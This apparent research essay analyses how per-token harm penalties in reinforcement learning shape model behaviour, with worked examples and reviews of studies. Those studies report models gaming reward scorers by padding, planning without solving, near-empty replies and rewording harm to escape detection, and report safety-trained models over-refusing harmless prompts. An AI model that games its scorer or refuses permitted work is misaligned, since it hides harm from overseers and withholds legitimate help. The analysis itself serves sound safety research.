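A small example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Suppose a technical question has only four possible responses:

| Response | Token scores | Task reward | Sum | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: safe technical answer | 100 at 0.02 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B: harmful answer | 10 at 0.9, 50 at 0.02 | 5 | 10.0 | 0.167 | 0.9 |
| C: the same harm, reworded | 90 at 0.03 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
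| D: refusal | 10 at 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The reference policy gives each response the same probability, and β is 1. The formula for the optimal policy then makes each response's probability proportional to exp(task reward − total penalty). For the change rule, the estimated harm is assumed to start at 0 and end at the number in the last column.

| Penalty | A: safe | B: harmful | C: reworded | D: refusal |
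|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 50% | 30% | 1% |
| Outcome-level, 5 on B and C | 93% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| Sum, λ = 1 | 46% | 0% | 38% | 15% |
| Sum, λ = 0.5 | 43% | 2% | 50% | 6% |
| Average, λ = 30 | 43% | 1% | 53% | 3% |
| Worst token, λ = 5.56 | 38% | 1% | 59% | 2% |
| First offence, λ = 5, threshold 0.5 | 37% | 1% | 61% | 2% |
| Change, λ = 5.56 | 38% | 1% | 59% | 2% |

Every penalty in the table costs B 5 points, except the sum with λ = 1, which costs it 10.

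The outcome-level penalty differs so much from the others because it uses a different scorer. In this example, its judge rates C as harmful, while the token scorer rates C's reworded text almost the same as safe text. If the judge also missed the harm in C, the outcome-level row would be identical to the first-offence row. None of the five rules can recover harm that the token scores don't show.

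The refusal's share, however, depends on the rule. With λ = 1, summing the token scores gives A a penalty of 2.0 points for 100 harmless tokens and the refusal a penalty of only 0.1. This lowers the odds of A against the refusal from about 20 to 1 to about 3 to 1, although neither response is harmful. A large enough λ would make the refusal the best response. Halving λ reduces this effect but puts C ahead of A, because C's extra penalty no longer outweighs its extra task reward.

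The sum also separates A from C for a poor reason. C's tokens score only 0.01 more than A's, and that difference matters because C has 90 tokens. If the model expressed C's content in 60 tokens with the same scores, the sum would be 1.8. The reworded harmful answer would then get a smaller penalty than the safe answer and rank above it at any λ.

Averaging removes most of the penalty for length, so the refusal's share drops to 3%. But it also lets the model reduce the penalty on a harmful response by padding it with bland tokens. If B gains 240 bland tokens at 0.02 each, its average falls from 0.167 to 0.049 and its penalty from 5 to 1.48. Its net score rises from 0 to 3.5, which is more than A's 3.4. If the padded answer replaces B among the four responses, the optimal policy gives it 33%. With more than 270 bland tokens, it becomes the best response. Under the sum with λ = 1, the same 240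 tokens would lower B's net score by another 4.8 points, and under the other three rules they would have no effect.

The uniform reference policy makes padding look easier than it would be in practice. The padding multiplies B's odds by about 34, so it gives no advantage if the reference policy is at least 34 times less likely to write the padded version than the plain one. How well the KL penalty prevents padding therefore depends on how often the reference policy pads its responses.

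The rules rank differently when harm is repeated. Suppose a longer version of B contains 50 more tokens of instructions at 0.9, and the extra detail raises its task reward from 5 to 6. The sum with λ = 1 adds 45 points to the penalty, and the average adds 10. The worst-token and first-offence rules add nothing, so under them the longer version is 2.7 times as likely as the original B. The change rule can add at most 0.56, because the estimate is already 0.9 and can't exceed 1. The last three rules discourage the first harmful passage but do little to limit what follows it.

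### Labels that later tokens inherit

The example gives B's bland tokens low scores, as if the scorer rated each token separately. But in Qwen3Guard's training labels, later tokens inherit the first unsafe token's label. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the same convention for errors in mathematical reasoning. Steps after an error build on it, so it is unclear whether they are correct on their own. Each label therefore applies to the whole solution up to that point, and every label after the first error is also "wrong".

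As in the bath example, summing labels of this kind charges for text that merely follows the harm. Suppose a perfect scorer gives 0 to every token before an offence at token k and 1 to every token from k onwards. The sum is then

$$h_1+h_2+\dots+h_T = T-k+1$$

The penalty is the number of tokens from the offence to the end of the response, so two offences at the same position receive the same penalty even if their severity is very different.

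If B's later tokens inherit the score of 0.9, the sum depends heavily on where the harmful tokens are. With the ten harmful tokens at the start, all 60 tokens score 0.9 and the sum is 54. With the harmful tokens at the end, the sum is still 10. At λ = 1, adding 240 bland tokens after the harm adds 216 points to the penalty, compared with 4.8 if they come before it. The optimal policy therefore shifts towards responses that put the harm late and stop soon afterwards. A 20-token warning to open a window and leave the room would add 18 points if it came after the harmful advice, although a user who had followed that advice would need it.

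Inherited labels don't prevent padding under the average rule either. Bland text still lowers the average, but only if it comes before the harm. The worst-token, first-offence and change rules give the same total with or without inheritance, if the change rule uses a running estimate of harm.

The change rule fails if the scores describe single tokens. In B, the score would rise to 0.9 during the harmful passage and fall back to 0.02 in the bland text after it. The fall would cancel nearly all of the penalty, and B's probability would return to 51%. A sum therefore needs scores for what each token adds, while the change rule needs scores for all the text so far. Streaming guards are usually trained on inherited labels, so summing their outputs usually means using the wrong kind of score.

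### Sums and worst steps in training

The closest experimental comparisons of these rules concern mathematical reasoning rather than harm. There, the policy receives a process reward model's step scores as rewards. Most of these scores are positive, so summing them encourages extra steps, whereas summing penalties would discourage them.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) added summed step scores to a reward for correct final answers and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO. The model was less accurate than one rewarded only for correct final answers. It had learned to write many short steps, such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97 without solving anything. Later in training, some steps were just one word or an emoji. One response earned a total of 146 in this way.

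Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, traced this kind of failure to the sum itself and tested the worst-step rule as a replacement. They trained a step scorer on human judgements of individual solution steps, then used it to train three models from the Qwen2.5 family on about 8,000 problems. If r_i is the score of step i out of n, and w is the worst step, the two rules give step t the following credit:

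$$G_t^{\text{sum}}=\sum_{i=t}^{n}\gamma^{\,i-t}r_i,\qquad G_t^{\text{min}}=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w\end{cases}$$

Under the worst-step rule, the steps that led to the worst one share responsibility for it, and later steps receive no credit or blame.

Suppose a solution has two planning steps that score 0.9 and 0.8, followed by a wrong calculation that scores −0.5. Without discounting, the sum is 1.2, so the solution earns a positive reward despite the error. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes this as a structural bias of sums, because a few high-scoring steps can compensate for incorrect ones. Adding another planning step worth 0.9 would raise the sum to 2.1 but leave the minimum at −0.5. Leaving out the calculation would raise the sum to 1.7 and the minimum to 0.8. Scoring a solution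 by its worst step therefore removes the incentive to add easy steps, but it still favors omitting a risky one.

To avoid rewriting their training code, Cheng and colleagues kept the sum but reweighted the scores first:

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{\exp(-r_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(-r_j/\tau)}\,r_i$$

When the temperature τ is small, almost all the weight goes to the lowest score, so the weighted sum of the scores is close to the minimum. As τ grows, the weights become equal and the sum approaches the average. In a test on one model, average accuracy was 45.6% with τ = 0.1, compared with 42.8% for both 0.01 and 1.0.

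The contrast with ordinary summation was much larger. In the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, training with summed scores collapsed at training step 25, even in a run that also used some verified final answers. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from an initial 39.5% to around 30%. With worst-step credit, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the model needed about 30% as many steps to match the accuracy of one trained only on verified answers.

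Without verified answers, training with worst-step credit still failed at about step 270. The total from the step scorer kept rising while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on the step scorer alone. When they supplied verified answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems, training remained stable and average accuracy reached 53.3%. They report 49.3% for the step scorer alone, although the five scores they list average 48.3%. Nearly all the improvement came from one benchmark, AMC23, so the evidence for greater stability is stronger than for greater accuracy.

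Verifying answers did not prevent collapse in every run. When the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores in another 7-billion-parameter model, training collapsed at step 365. A few long, highly repetitive responses had passed the answer check, and the model learned to imitate them within five updates. Treating detected repetition as incorrect didn't help much, because the model learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

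### Three failures with different causes

Cheng and colleagues describe three ways their models exploited the step scorer. A developer would have to fix each one in a different place.

The first was planning without solving, caused by the summed objective. In one example, the model was asked to compute a sum of trigonometric terms, but it wrote seven headed steps about which identities to use and never substituted a number. Planning steps scored well and solution steps risked errors, so summing the scores pushed the model to plan rather than solve.

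*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* reports a similar failure in agents that edit video.

In that 2026 study, the reward for good intermediate behavior kept rising after update 30 while the reward for the finished edit fell. The agents kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. Reducing the intermediate reward's weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented this, and the agents then scored 0.568 on three task types, against 0.559 with outcome rewards alone. A developer couldn't simply phase out a safety penalty, but could shift its weight to an outcome-level penalty.

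In the second failure, the baseline caused the model to write its response as one enormous step. A baseline is an amount that the algorithm subtracts from the reward to make updates less noisy, and it shouldn't depend on what the model does next. Here, the algorithm subtracted the average step reward of the other responses once for every step, so a response with more steps lost more, even if its total reward was the same. Since a double line break marked the end of a step, the model stopped using them. The objective didn't favor this behavior, and computing the baseline per token fixed the problem. With penalties, the average step reward would be negative, so the same faulty baseline would favor more steps.

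The third failure was a reply with almost no content, such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. This happened around step 270. Cheng and colleagues attribute it to the scorer, which processes text from left to right and gives such a reply a high score because it has no information that no solution will follow. The worst-step objective contributes too, since an empty reply contains no bad step. A harm scorer would correctly rate "Thank you." as harmless, so a better scorer wouldn't solve the equivalent problem in safety training, where only the task reward makes an empty reply worse than a useful one.

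### Averages, first errors and changes in training

Gao and colleagues tested the average rule, which divides by length, on artificial solutions. When they repeated the last sentence of a correct solution enough times, the padded version scored higher than the original. This confirms the incentive to pad, but they didn't train a model with that rule.

In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained three models with a reward that combined the average of the step scores with a reward for the correct answer, given at the last token. Across eight mathematics benchmarks, the models scored between 1.4 and 3.1 percentage points lower than with the correct-answer reward alone. This shows that a poor combination of step scores can hurt performance even when the model receives only one number per response, though the experiment doesn't show whether padding was the reason.

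The paper's own method is close to the first-offence rule. It uses the step scorer only to find the first step with a score below 0.8, on the grounds that the location of the first error has a clear right answer, while the exact score of a step often doesn't. Wrong solutions then receive partial credit for the text before that step. This method beat the correct-answer reward by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average.

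The first version of the method let the model gain credit by splitting one large faulty step into many small ones, so that more of its text came before the first error. Removing credit from the last part of the error-free text greatly reduced the splitting. A safety penalty applied per sentence or per step could have the same weakness, because the model controls where those units end.

Gao and colleagues proposed two other repairs. The first, called Clip, subtracts a threshold from each step score and sets any positive result to zero, so only bad steps affect the total. The equivalent for a harm penalty would be to penalize only the part of a token's score above a threshold. In the four-response example, with a threshold of 0.05 and λ = 1, A would no longer be penalized for its length, and the refusal's share would fall from 15% to 2%. But C would also receive no penalty, and its share would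 rise from 38% to 61%.

The second repair, Delta, uses the difference between the scores of neighboring steps, so repeating a step no longer builds up reward. Both repairs stabilized training in models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, developed a change rule based on probabilities. Their scorer estimates h(t), the probability that step t is the first to go wrong if all earlier steps were right. The step then earns log(1 − h(t)), and these rewards add up to the logarithm of the estimated probability that the whole solution is right:

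$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\big(1-h(t)\big)=\log\prod_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-h(t)\big)=\log S(T)$$

Every reward is zero or negative, so this is also a sum of penalties. It can avoid the ordinary sum's bias against long responses because each score measures only the new risk from one step. If each token in response A had a 0.02 probability of being harmful, given that all earlier tokens were safe, A would have only a 13% chance of being safe. To predict the safety of whole responses accurately, a scorer would have to give A's tokens much lower scores.

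In training without verified answers, models trained with this rule scored 77.8% on MATH500, compared with 76.0% for worst-step credit and 71.6% for ordinary step scores. Worst-step credit did better on AMC23, with 70.0% against 67.5%. Models trained on ordinary step scores again wrote long, repetitive text as their reward rose and their accuracy fell.

The researchers also tried rewarding each step with the logarithm of an ordinary step score. Because that reward is never positive, additional steps can't raise the total, and responses became much shorter, as expected from a summed penalty. But response length also collapsed when each step earned 1 − h(t), which is never negative, so the sign of the rewards can't fully explain why responses got shorter.

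## Do per-token penalties teach a model to stop early or refuse?

A per-token penalty gives a model more incentive to stop early or refuse if it also penalizes harmless text. The strength of this effect depends on how much reward and how much penalty the rest of the response would add. Models trained with outcome-level safety rewards also fall back on refusals, so frequent refusals after safety training don't show that a per-token penalty caused them.

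### When does stopping pay?

Suppose a model has written t tokens and could end its response there. It has already incurred the penalties on those tokens, so they don't affect the choice. Let G_t be the task reward that a particular continuation would add. Without a KL penalty, continuing is better than stopping only if

$$G_t > \lambda\,(h_{t+1}+h_{t+2}+\dots+h_T)$$

Under an outcome-level penalty, continuing a response adds a penalty of λ times the rise in the harm score between the text so far and the finished response. With a good scorer, a harmless continuation adds no penalty, so adding helpful text always increases the total reward. Under a penalty summed over tokens, false alarms add a penalty even when the continuation is harmless.

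With a KL penalty, the optimal policy shifts gradually instead of switching at a threshold. Writing C_t for the right-hand side above, the optimal odds of that continuation against stopping are

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{continue})}{\pi^*(\text{stop})}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{continue})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{stop})}\,\exp\left(\frac{G_t-C_t}{\beta}\right)$$

The same comparison at the start of a response shows when refusing beats answering. In the earlier example with four responses, the safe answer had a task reward of 4 and a false-alarm score of 0.02 per token. The refusal had a task reward of 1 and a total penalty of 0.1, which left it with 0.9. At λ = 1, an answer of T tokens scores less than the refusal when

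$$4-0.02\,T<0.9, \quad\text{or}\quad T>155$$

The answer scores lower than the refusal once it passes 155 tokens, even though nothing in it is harmful. Halving λ raises this threshold to 305 tokens, and doubling λ lowers it to 80. With β = 1 and a reference policy equally likely to write either response, a 100-token answer is three times as likely as the refusal, but the refusal is 18 times as likely as a 300-token answer. If the reference policy is ten times as likely to answer as to refuse, the two become equally likely at about 270 tokens instead of 155.

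The length at which an answer's expected score falls below a refusal's depends on the rule for combining scores. Under the change rule, there is no such length as long as the estimated harm stays level. Under the first-offence rule with λ = 5 and one random false alarm per 1,000 tokens, it is about 940 tokens.

### Shorter answers come before refusals

The calculation above gives the answer the same task reward at any length. Most answers become more useful as they go on, with the most important material first. Suppose an answer of n tokens has a task reward of 4(1 − e^(−n/50)), which rises quickly and levels off near 4. The model should then stop when the next token would add less task reward than it costs:

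| λ | Best answer length | Task reward | Penalty | Net score | Refusal's net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 104 tokens | 3.5 | 1.04 | 2.46 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 69 tokens | 3.0 | 1.39 | 1.61 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 35 tokens | 2.0 | 1.39 | 0.61 | 0.80 |

As λ rises, the best answer gets shorter, until at about λ = 1.7 the best response switches from an answer of roughly 42 tokens to a refusal. A developer who tests only for refusals would therefore miss the earlier loss of later details, examples and caveats from answers.

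Some tasks give no credit for partial work. A half-written program is usually worthless, so stopping early avoids some of the penalty but loses all the task reward. For these tasks, the best policy is either to finish the task or not to start it.

### Why the cheapest refusal is the earliest

Every token a model writes before refusing adds to the penalty and usually adds nothing to the task reward. With λ = 1 and a penalty of 0.02 per token, refusing after 95 tokens of harmless text raises the total penalty by 1.9 compared with refusing immediately. Under an outcome-level penalty or the change rule, the delay adds no penalty if the earlier text is harmless.

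Past penalties also make it less worthwhile to switch to a refusal later. Take an answer of 250 tokens that is worth 4 only when complete. At the start, finishing it would give 4 − 5 = −1, so refusing is better. After 95 tokens, the remaining penalty has fallen to 3.1, so finishing would give 4 − 3.1 = 0.9, the same as switching to a refusal. After that, finishing is better. A summed penalty on harmless text therefore favors refusing at the first token or not at all.

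After a harmful passage, by contrast, inherited labels make stopping at once the cheapest choice, since even a warning would add to the penalty.

### An early experiment on length

The clearest evidence that the price on short segments affects length comes from the question-answering experiment by Wu and colleagues in 2023. They trained T5-large, an early language model, to answer questions from supplied passages. The relevance reward was +1 for a sub-sentence in which the scorer found no irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, and −1 otherwise. Keeping the weights on factual accuracy and completeness fixed, the researchers varied the weight on relevance:

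| Weight on relevance | Average length | Sub-sentences rated relevant | Sentences rated factual | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 110 tokens | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 |
| 0.3 | 99 tokens | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |
| 0.4 | 75 tokens | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 |

On a separate set of questions, removing the relevance score entirely raised the average answer length from 102 to 179 tokens, and the model copied large amounts of text from the passages. Wu and colleagues suggest that the relevance score discouraged background information and references to the passages. This made answers shorter, but less complete and less accurate.

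The stopping condition gives a similar explanation. If a sub-sentence has probability p of being rated relevant, its expected relevance reward is (2p − 1) times the weight. This is negative when p is below 1/2, so the model should then include the sub-sentence only if the other two rewards outweigh the penalty. Raising the weight makes this less likely. The scorer was correct about 70% of the time, and its mistakes mostly involved background information, which was also the easiest material to leave out.

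This experiment has limited bearing on safety penalties. It measured relevance rather than harm, and relevant text earned a positive reward, so longer answers could earn more, which is impossible under a pure penalty. The researchers also didn't compare the sub-sentence rewards with the same total paid at the end of the response. The experiment therefore shows the effect of the score given to each segment, but not the effect of when the model receives it.

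### Refusals without per-token penalties

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a reinforcement learning experiment in which the model learned to refuse almost everything, even though the safety signal was a single number for each response. The team trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, only on harmful prompts. The first version of the reward was 1 if the guard model rated both the written reasoning and the final answer as safe, and 0 otherwise, regardless of whether the answer was helpful.

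The second version, a hybrid reward, used a helpfulness score from another model but capped it at −10 for unsafe responses and at −5 for refusals. The cap on refusals applied even when the prompt was harmful. To avoid rewarding the model for fooling its own guard, the team used two other judges for the final test:

| Mode | Training reward | Safe, Qwen3-235B judge | Safe, WildGuard judge | Refusals |
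|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | None | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Without reasoning | Safety only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Without reasoning | Hybrid | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |
| With reasoning | None | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% |
| With reasoning | Safety only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 95.2% |
| With reasoning | Hybrid | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% |

The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 benign ones, so a model that refused every harmful prompt and answered every benign one would refuse 90.5% of the set. The model without reasoning refused 96.6%, so it must have refused at least 135 of the 210 benign prompts. This is clear over-refusal, though less extreme than the overall rate makes it look.

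The hybrid reward nearly eliminated refusals, but it is unclear how much it reduced safety. In the mode without reasoning, the share of safe responses was 13.2 points lower than with the safety-only reward according to one judge, and 1.9 points lower according to the other.

The safety-only reward doesn't explicitly favor refusing. All safe responses earn 1, so without a KL penalty, a policy that always gives safe answers and never refuses earns as much reward as one that always refuses. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy keeps the relative odds of any two safe responses to a prompt the same as in the reference policy. Most of the original model's safe responses weren't refusals, so only shifting probability away from unsafe text would probably have left many safe answers in place.

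Two things could explain why training went so much further. First, the guard also withheld the reward from responses it labeled "controversial", and a refusal is less likely to get that label than an answer about a sensitive topic. This is the false-alarm problem at the level of whole responses. Second, refusals to different prompts use much the same words, so rewarding one can make the model more likely to refuse other prompts. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

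Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, found the same failure in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. When they trained it on harmful prompts with only a safety reward, the reward soon reached its maximum, responses became much shorter, and the model also refused harmless prompts. They note that unrelated or blank replies could also earn the full safety reward, much like the near-empty replies Cheng and colleagues saw under step rewards.

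They addressed this by mixing in harmless prompts, including some that looked harmful, and rewarding helpfulness on them. They tried mixtures with 10% to 90% harmful prompts. A larger share of harmful prompts made the model safer but also led to more refusals and shorter reasoning. Over-refusal therefore depends on the training data as well as the penalty, because a model trained only on harmful prompts may never lose reward for refusing.

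In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly rewarded models for answering harmless prompts. Their models could look up safety rules while reasoning. A safe response to a harmful prompt earned 1.5. On a harmless prompt about a sensitive topic, a safe response earned 0.5, plus 1.0 if it answered the question, so a refusal lost two-thirds of the available reward.

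Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on example responses, which raised its average over-refusal rate from 6.0% to 16.3%. Reinforcement learning brought the rate back to 6.0%, while average safety rose from 96.0% to 98.9%. The reinforcement learning stage also changed how much weight training gave to responses that looked up rules, so the compliance reward may not account for all of the improvement.

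Another option is to score reasoning and answers separately. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) does this and reports less over-refusal than with the method of Kim, Tajwar and colleagues.

### A bias towards refusal words

Safety training can also make refusal words more likely whatever the user asks. Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, using a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained with DPO, first for helpfulness and then for safety. They trained it on preferences between whole responses, with no per-token penalties.

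The researchers fed the model 500 prompts made of random tokens, each followed by random response text. At each of the first 20 positions in the response, they compared the model's score for every possible next token before and after safety training. Because the prompts were meaningless, any consistent change had to be independent of their content. The scores of words that typically open a refusal rose much more than those of other words. This bias varied by position and grew when they weakened the KL penalty relative to the safety objective.

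Tran and colleagues attribute the bias to overfitting on safety data that covers too few topics. The wording of the training examples does not fully explain it, because they found a similar bias after removing nearly 2,000 responses that began with negative words and retraining the model.

They then subtracted the measured bias from the model's token scores during generation. For one model, this raised its helpfulness win rate against the original fine-tuned model from 59% to 67%, and it remained about as safe. Some responses no longer opened with a refusal but were still unhelpful.

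This bias differs from the refusals that follow from the stopping condition. If every plausible response to a prompt is harmless, an accurate outcome-level penalty leaves the optimal policy for that prompt unchanged. Any increase in refusals there means that training has missed the optimum, perhaps because the same network parameters handle both harmful and harmless prompts. When a summed penalty includes false alarms, however, the optimal policy itself refuses more on harmless prompts. Broader training data could reduce the bias, but training closer to the optimum would strengthen the effect of the false alarms.

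### Where in a response do refusals begin?

Ordinary models already refuse at the beginning of a response, so even if a per-token penalty gives early refusals the smallest penalty, its effect would be hard to detect from the position of refusals. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) examined seven models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on 2,650 prompts, always taking the most likely next token. Of the 91 refusals that Qwen2.5-7B gave to one set of 100 harmful prompts, 87 began with "I'm sorry, but I".

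Whether a model would refuse was largely settled before it wrote anything. A probe at the last token of the prompt could predict refusal. Given one prompt that a model refused and one that it answered, the probe ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time in all seven models.

Howard and colleagues found that late refusals, which start out as compliance and decline later, made up less than 1% of refusals. Their detector, which recognizes refusals by their opening words, missed between 2.5% and 20.3% of refusals, depending on the model, but only 4.3% of the missed ones were late refusals. The researchers stopped each response at 128 tokens, so they could not have found refusals that came after that.

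The experiment didn't test per-token penalties, but it shows what such a test would need. Models normally start out refusing early, so early refusals after training with a per-token penalty are weak evidence that the penalty caused them. A better test would train one model with a per-token penalty and another with an outcome-level penalty, then compare how often late refusals turn into early ones. The KL penalty would also favor early refusals in both models, because the reference policy is much more likely to refuse in its first words than halfway through an answer.

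The position of a refusal in a training response can affect which prompts a model refuses. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 responses that declined harmful requests. They kept the explanations in those responses as similar as possible, but moved the sentence that declined the request to the beginning, middle or end. They tested the models on harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as where to shoot a good photo.

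| Refusal sentence in training | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless questions answered | Mistral-7B, harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 39% | 49% |
| Middle | 58% | 57% |
| End | 60% | 60% |
| Removed, explanation kept | 71% | 75% |

The models complied with 4% or fewer of the harmful requests wherever the sentence stood, and with up to 6% when it was missing. Kim and Kim conclude that stock refusal sentences encourage a model to react to superficial features of a prompt, such as a word that sounds violent. The models were trained by supervised fine-tuning, with no penalties or rewards, but the results suggest that a penalty on each token before a refusal could affect over-refusal as well as length. It would discourage responses that explain the problem first, and models trained on those responses over-refused less. At 0.02 per token, a 40-token explanation before the refusal would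 lower the score by 0.8, almost as much as the net score of the refusal in the earlier example.

### When early refusal is worth rewarding

The case for penalizing individual steps is stronger for models that act through tools. Writing a harmless paragraph before declining hurts nobody, but a model that opens a private file and follows instructions hidden in it may have caused damage by the time it stops.

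Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, argue that a single score at the end often fails to distinguish an immediate refusal from a late abort, because both can end in similar states. They had a judge model compare pairs of complete runs and choose the safer and more appropriate one. A run's reward depended on how many comparisons it won, so training could favor early refusal without any per-step penalty.

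The effect on over-refusal varied by model. After training, Phi-4's refusal rate on benign tasks in one benchmark fell from 43% to 19%, but its refusal rate on harmful tasks also fell, from 94% to 88%. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's refusal rate on benign tasks rose from 13% to 23%. The method also taught the models to write explicit safety checks, so the pairwise reward alone may not explain these changes. The results do show that an outcome-level signal can reflect timing if the judge sees the entire run.

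### Rewarding safe help

OpenAI's safe-completion training tries to make bare refusals less attractive by giving credit for safe help. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward for the final response that multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

$$r = h\times s$$

In this formula, h is helpfulness and s is safety. A response can score high on helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by helping indirectly, for example by clearly explaining why it can't comply and suggesting safe alternatives. A curt refusal is safe but earns little because h is low, and a seriously unsafe answer earns nothing because s is zero.

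The product can also be written as h − h(1 − s), which is a task reward minus a penalty whose coefficient is the response's own helpfulness. This coefficient never gets large enough for a small risk alone to make refusing attractive. A useful answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.9 scores 0.81, while a refusal that offers alternatives, with h = 0.5 and s = 1, scores 0.5. If the developer instead subtracted a penalty with a fixed coefficient, such as 5(1 − s), the answer would score 0.4 and the refusal would win. The disadvantage of the product is that a dangerous answer can never score below zero, so it never scores worse than a completely useless reply.

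OpenAI compared safe-completion training with training that rewarded correct decisions to comply or refuse. It trained two models that differed only in their safety training and tested them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about as safe on clearly benign or malicious ones. Its safe responses to malicious prompts were also more helpful, by an average of more than one point on a four-point scale.

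Part of this gain follows from the scale, which, like the training reward, gives hard refusals the lowest score and safe alternatives more points. More independent evidence comes from human reviewers, who compared responses to 2,000 prompts related to illicit behavior without seeing OpenAI's safety policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other response in 30%.

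The released models showed a similar pattern. Reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses as safe, compared with 85% for the older o3. GPT-5 Thinking had safe-completion training and o3 had refusal training, but the two models also differ in many other ways, so the controlled pair is better evidence. In that pair, however, Yuan and colleagues also changed the example responses used before reinforcement learning, to teach the model to choose between a direct answer, a partial answer and a refusal with alternatives. The improvement therefore came from the combined method, not from the product formula alone.

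A developer could also give this reward as the model writes, by applying the change rule to a running estimate of h × s. A late refusal that offers useful alternatives would then earn as much as an early one of the same quality.

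## Do penalties teach a model to reword harm instead of avoiding it?

A model can lower its harm penalty by refusing, or by rewording harmful content so that the scorer rates it as less harmful. Rewording would gain nothing with a perfect scorer, but real scorers misjudge some text, and the formula for the optimal policy shows how much the model gains from each mistake.

### What a scoring error does to the optimum

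Split the sum of a response's token scores into the harm the response actually does and the scorer's error:

$$D(y)=H_{\text{true}}(y)+E(y)$$

E is negative when the scorer rates a response as less harmful than it is. Substituting this into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y|x)\ \propto\ \pi^*_{\text{true}}(y|x)\,\exp\left(-\frac{\lambda E(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here π*_true is the optimal policy under a perfect scorer, and ∝ means "equal up to a constant for each prompt". If the scorer misses an amount u of a response's harm, the odds of that response against a correctly scored one are exp(λu/β) times what they should be. In the earlier example with four responses, the scorer missed a penalty of λu = 5 on the reworded answer, and β was 1, so the odds of that answer against the safe one were about 148 times what they should have been.

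Even if the scorer completely misses a reworded harmful answer, the penalty doesn't change the odds between that answer and the safe one. Both escape the penalty, so both become more likely by the same factor. How much harm moves into new wording therefore depends heavily on how often the model would have written the reworded version without the penalty.

Suppose the reference policy gives a plainly harmful answer 50% of the time, a safe answer 49.5% and a reworded harmful answer 0.5%. Their task rewards are 5, 4 and 4.5 respectively, and β is 1. The two harmful answers do equal harm, but the scorer gives the plain one 0.9 and the reworded one 0.1. The safe answer scores 0.

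| λ | Plain harm | Reworded harm | Safe answer | Reworded share of all harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.0% | 0.4% | 26.6% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 2.9% | 1.0% | 96.1% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 0.6% | 99.4% | 95% |

At λ = 10, the penalty cuts total harm from 73% of responses to less than 1%, but nearly all the remaining harm is reworded. An evaluation that reported only the last column would make a very effective penalty look like a failure. An evaluation that measured harm with the training scorer would miss most of the remaining harm.

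The example also depends on the scorer giving the reworded answer at least a small penalty. If the reworded answer scored 0, its probability would rise to 1.6%, and increasing λ would not lower it.

### Errors that grow with length

When a developer sums token scores, the errors add up too. Suppose some style of writing leads the scorer to rate every token 0.02 too low. The total error is then 0.02 times the number of tokens. If the errors are instead independent, with a mean of zero and a typical size of 0.02, they partly cancel, and the total grows only with the square root of the length. With λ and β both equal to 1, the difference is large:

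| Length | Same error on every token: total | Effect on odds | Independent errors: typical total | Effect on odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.5 | 1.6 times | 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 100 tokens | 2 | 7.4 times | 0.2 | 1.2 times |
| 400 tokens | 8 | 3,000 times | 0.4 | 1.5 times |

A systematic error too small to notice on one token can dominate the total penalty for a long response, because it adds up across tokens. Tests of a scorer's accuracy on single tokens or sentences don't reveal this, because they count errors without checking whether the errors are in the same direction.

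Independent errors can still do some harm. A fixed scorer makes the same errors every time it scores the same text, so the optimal policy favors text whose errors happen to add up to a low total. If the scorer instead made new random errors with a mean of zero each time, they would not affect the optimal policy, because training maximizes expected reward and the errors would average out.

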